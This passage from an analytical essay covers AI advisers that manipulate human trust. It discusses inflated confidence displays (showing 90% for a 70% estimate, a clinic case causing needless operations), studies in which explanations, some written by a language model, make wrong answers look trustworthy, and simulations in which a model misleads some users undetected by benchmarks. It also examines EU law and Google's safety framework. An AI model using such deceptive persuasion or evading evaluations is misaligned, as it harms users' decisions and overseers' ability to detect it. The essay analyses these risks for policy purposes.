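A one-step objective does the most damage when the system exaggerates. In the invented series of a hundred moles, the exaggerating system with a one-step objective did worse than one that always displayed its real estimate, and planning ahead added almost nothing to the second system's score. A designer who gives up exaggeration can therefore give up planning too with little loss in score, and the objective then doesn't reward learning how trust recovers.

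#### Freezing and deleting

Passing no training signal back to the predictor has the clearest drawback, because a frozen predictor loses the 1.8 points that Amin and colleagues' classifier gained from training with a simulated user. A developer could recover part of such a gain by training the predictor on answers from people who saw no advice, which contain no information about when people defer to advice.

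Deletion costs nothing at first, but if the staff later change or the instructions claim a different accuracy, the designer has to collect new data before refitting the rule. That is cheap at the slider study's prices, but a few hundred dermatologists would cost far more than a few hundred crowd workers. Deletion also destroys the evidence an auditor would need to check whether the designers had good grounds for a rule that turns 70% into 90%.

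Many systems log the advice and the final decision, so ordinary use then starts to replace the deleted records. These logs are less useful than the original data while the display rule stays fixed, because without random shifts like those in the slider study, they can't separate the effect of a high figure from that of an easy question. If the hospital changes its rule, or two hospitals use different rules, comparing the logs recovers some of that information.

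### Steering from the interface alone

Keeping the model of people inside the interface can keep that knowledge out of the AI, but users see only the interface, and whoever controls it can steer them whatever the AI contains. Li and Yin's experiment with tuned explanations shows this most clearly, because their search for a persuasive explanation never consulted the AI. The search also had to leave the recommendation unchanged, which amounts to a ban on changing the answer, yet the explanations still biased people's decisions on most of the tasks.

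Li and Yin call for protecting interaction data, making explanations themselves more secure, and educating users beforehand. How much data protection would help depends on who the users are. Li and Yin's response models needed data from 272 people, who each earned at most $2.20, so payments for all four tasks came to less than $600. A manipulator who wanted to influence the general public could afford to collect new data. Data on dermatologists or judges are much harder to replace, so a stolen log of their interactions could make a real difference.

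Some manipulators wouldn't need interaction data. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, February 2026) reports a study of misleading explanations written by a general-purpose language model that had learned nothing from the participants. The attacker they consider can alter the explanation on its way to the user but can't change the AI's answer. The 205 participants, recruited online and at an American university, each saw 40 exam-style questions in random order, with an AI's answer and an explanation for each. Ten answers were right and had valid explanations. The other 30 were wrong, and the explanations defended them. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

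The explanation was the reason in about 65% of cases, whether the answer was right or wrong. In those cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference chance could easily explain.

| | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rating based on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Rating based on the participant's own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
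| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |

The near-equality in the top row partly reflects how the researchers sorted the answers. Someone who knew enough to see that an answer was wrong would usually have given their own knowledge as the reason, which takes them out of that row. Over all questions, trust was about 0.4 points lower when the answer was wrong, so participants could tell wrong answers from right ones to some extent. But on difficult questions, as in biology and medicine, where answers were hard to check, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones.

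Fan and colleagues measured stated trust, not decisions. Every answer came with an explanation, so the study can't show how much people would have trusted the same wrong answers without one. The participants were not professionals, and doctors might respond differently. Still, trust fell only from about 4.9 to 4.5 over the session, even though three quarters of the answers were wrong.

The study shows a limit to the argument that knowledge can be confined. A rule for displaying two numbers has room for little knowledge, but an interface that writes its own explanations may contain a language model, which already has general knowledge of people. Developers could still keep what they learn from users out of the predictor, but the interface would start with most of the competence. Fan and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, restricting how freely the system can word an explanation and checking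 every figure and citation against a database so that the screen can mark it as verified or not. Like the two-number rule, both measures would limit how the interface can persuade people. They would also make it less useful, though how much less is unknown.

### Two kinds of rule

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain AI practices, including some forms of manipulation. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and authorities must assess each case individually. *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, says the manipulation ban applies when a system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique, its objective or effect is to distort behaviour materially, and significant harm is reasonably likely. The Act's text,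 as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, specifies that the system must distort people's behaviour "by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The European Commission's non-binding *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* treat the technique and the distortion as separate components.

Whether the ban applies therefore depends on a system's technique, effect and harm, not its size. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's view is that the ban covers any AI system, whether built for one purpose or many, including those companies develop for their own use. The ban can therefore apply to an adviser with a two-number display rule.

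Whether the ban would catch such an adviser depends on what the display does. If it shows 91% so that a reader who flattens probabilities will believe the true 80%, it informs that reader without impairing their judgment. Showing 90% for an estimate of 70% is arguably a deceptive technique. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the prohibition applies even without an intention to manipulate, so the designer's good intentions wouldn't settle the matter. But if the display improves decisions on average, significant harm is hard to show, except perhaps for a patient who went home because the display had changed "benign, 90%" to "benign, 96%".

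The clinic's version is a much easier case. It deceives the dermatologist, changes the decision and leads to needless operations. The Act's preamble, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, counts important adverse effects on physical or psychological health or financial interests as significant harm. Under the preamble's Recital 29, common and lawful commercial practices, for example in advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation, but that would hardly cover false medical probabilities.

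A companion ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, according to Paul, Weiss. Credulity isn't on the list, so a chatbot that picked out easily misled users would come under this ban only if their credulity stemmed from one of those conditions. The ban on manipulative techniques could still apply to how it then treated those users.

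Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy for its most advanced models, sets levels of capability that would pose a severe risk without safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts over the course of interactions, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google calls the level exploratory and expects that it may change substantially. Google DeepMind (2026) describes measuring both how well a model manipulates people and how often it tries, but the level is defined by what a model can do.

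The framework recommends protecting the weights of a model at this level against theft, which Article 5's test doesn't cover. It treats a model below every level as an acceptable risk, because such a model should lack the abilities that a severe scenario requires. The framework doesn't apply to a two-number display rule or a response model with 1,200 weights, since neither is a frontier model and neither could cause harm on that scale.

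The framework could apply to a frontier language model trained on users' reactions. After each round of further training, Google checks its models for material changes in capability, using their characteristics and general benchmarks, and may add lighter versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities. General benchmarks may not be enough, because in Williams and colleagues' simulations, standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy mostly failed to detect a model that had learned to mislead a small group of users. The framework also has no legal force of its own. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. They describe most risk management as voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are starting to turn some practices into law.

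Of the two, only Article 5 would apply to an ordinary reliance optimizer, and only through what the optimizer does to people. The dermatologist's response model deploys no technique and harms nobody while it sits unused on a company's server. If the company sold the whole adviser to the clinic's owner, the Commission would expect the company to have built safeguards against misuse into the product and to forbid prohibited uses in the contract. Those expectations apply to the product. Data protection law would be the main law covering the response model and the records behind it, which Li and Yin want secured, and it would apply only if they identified the people in them.
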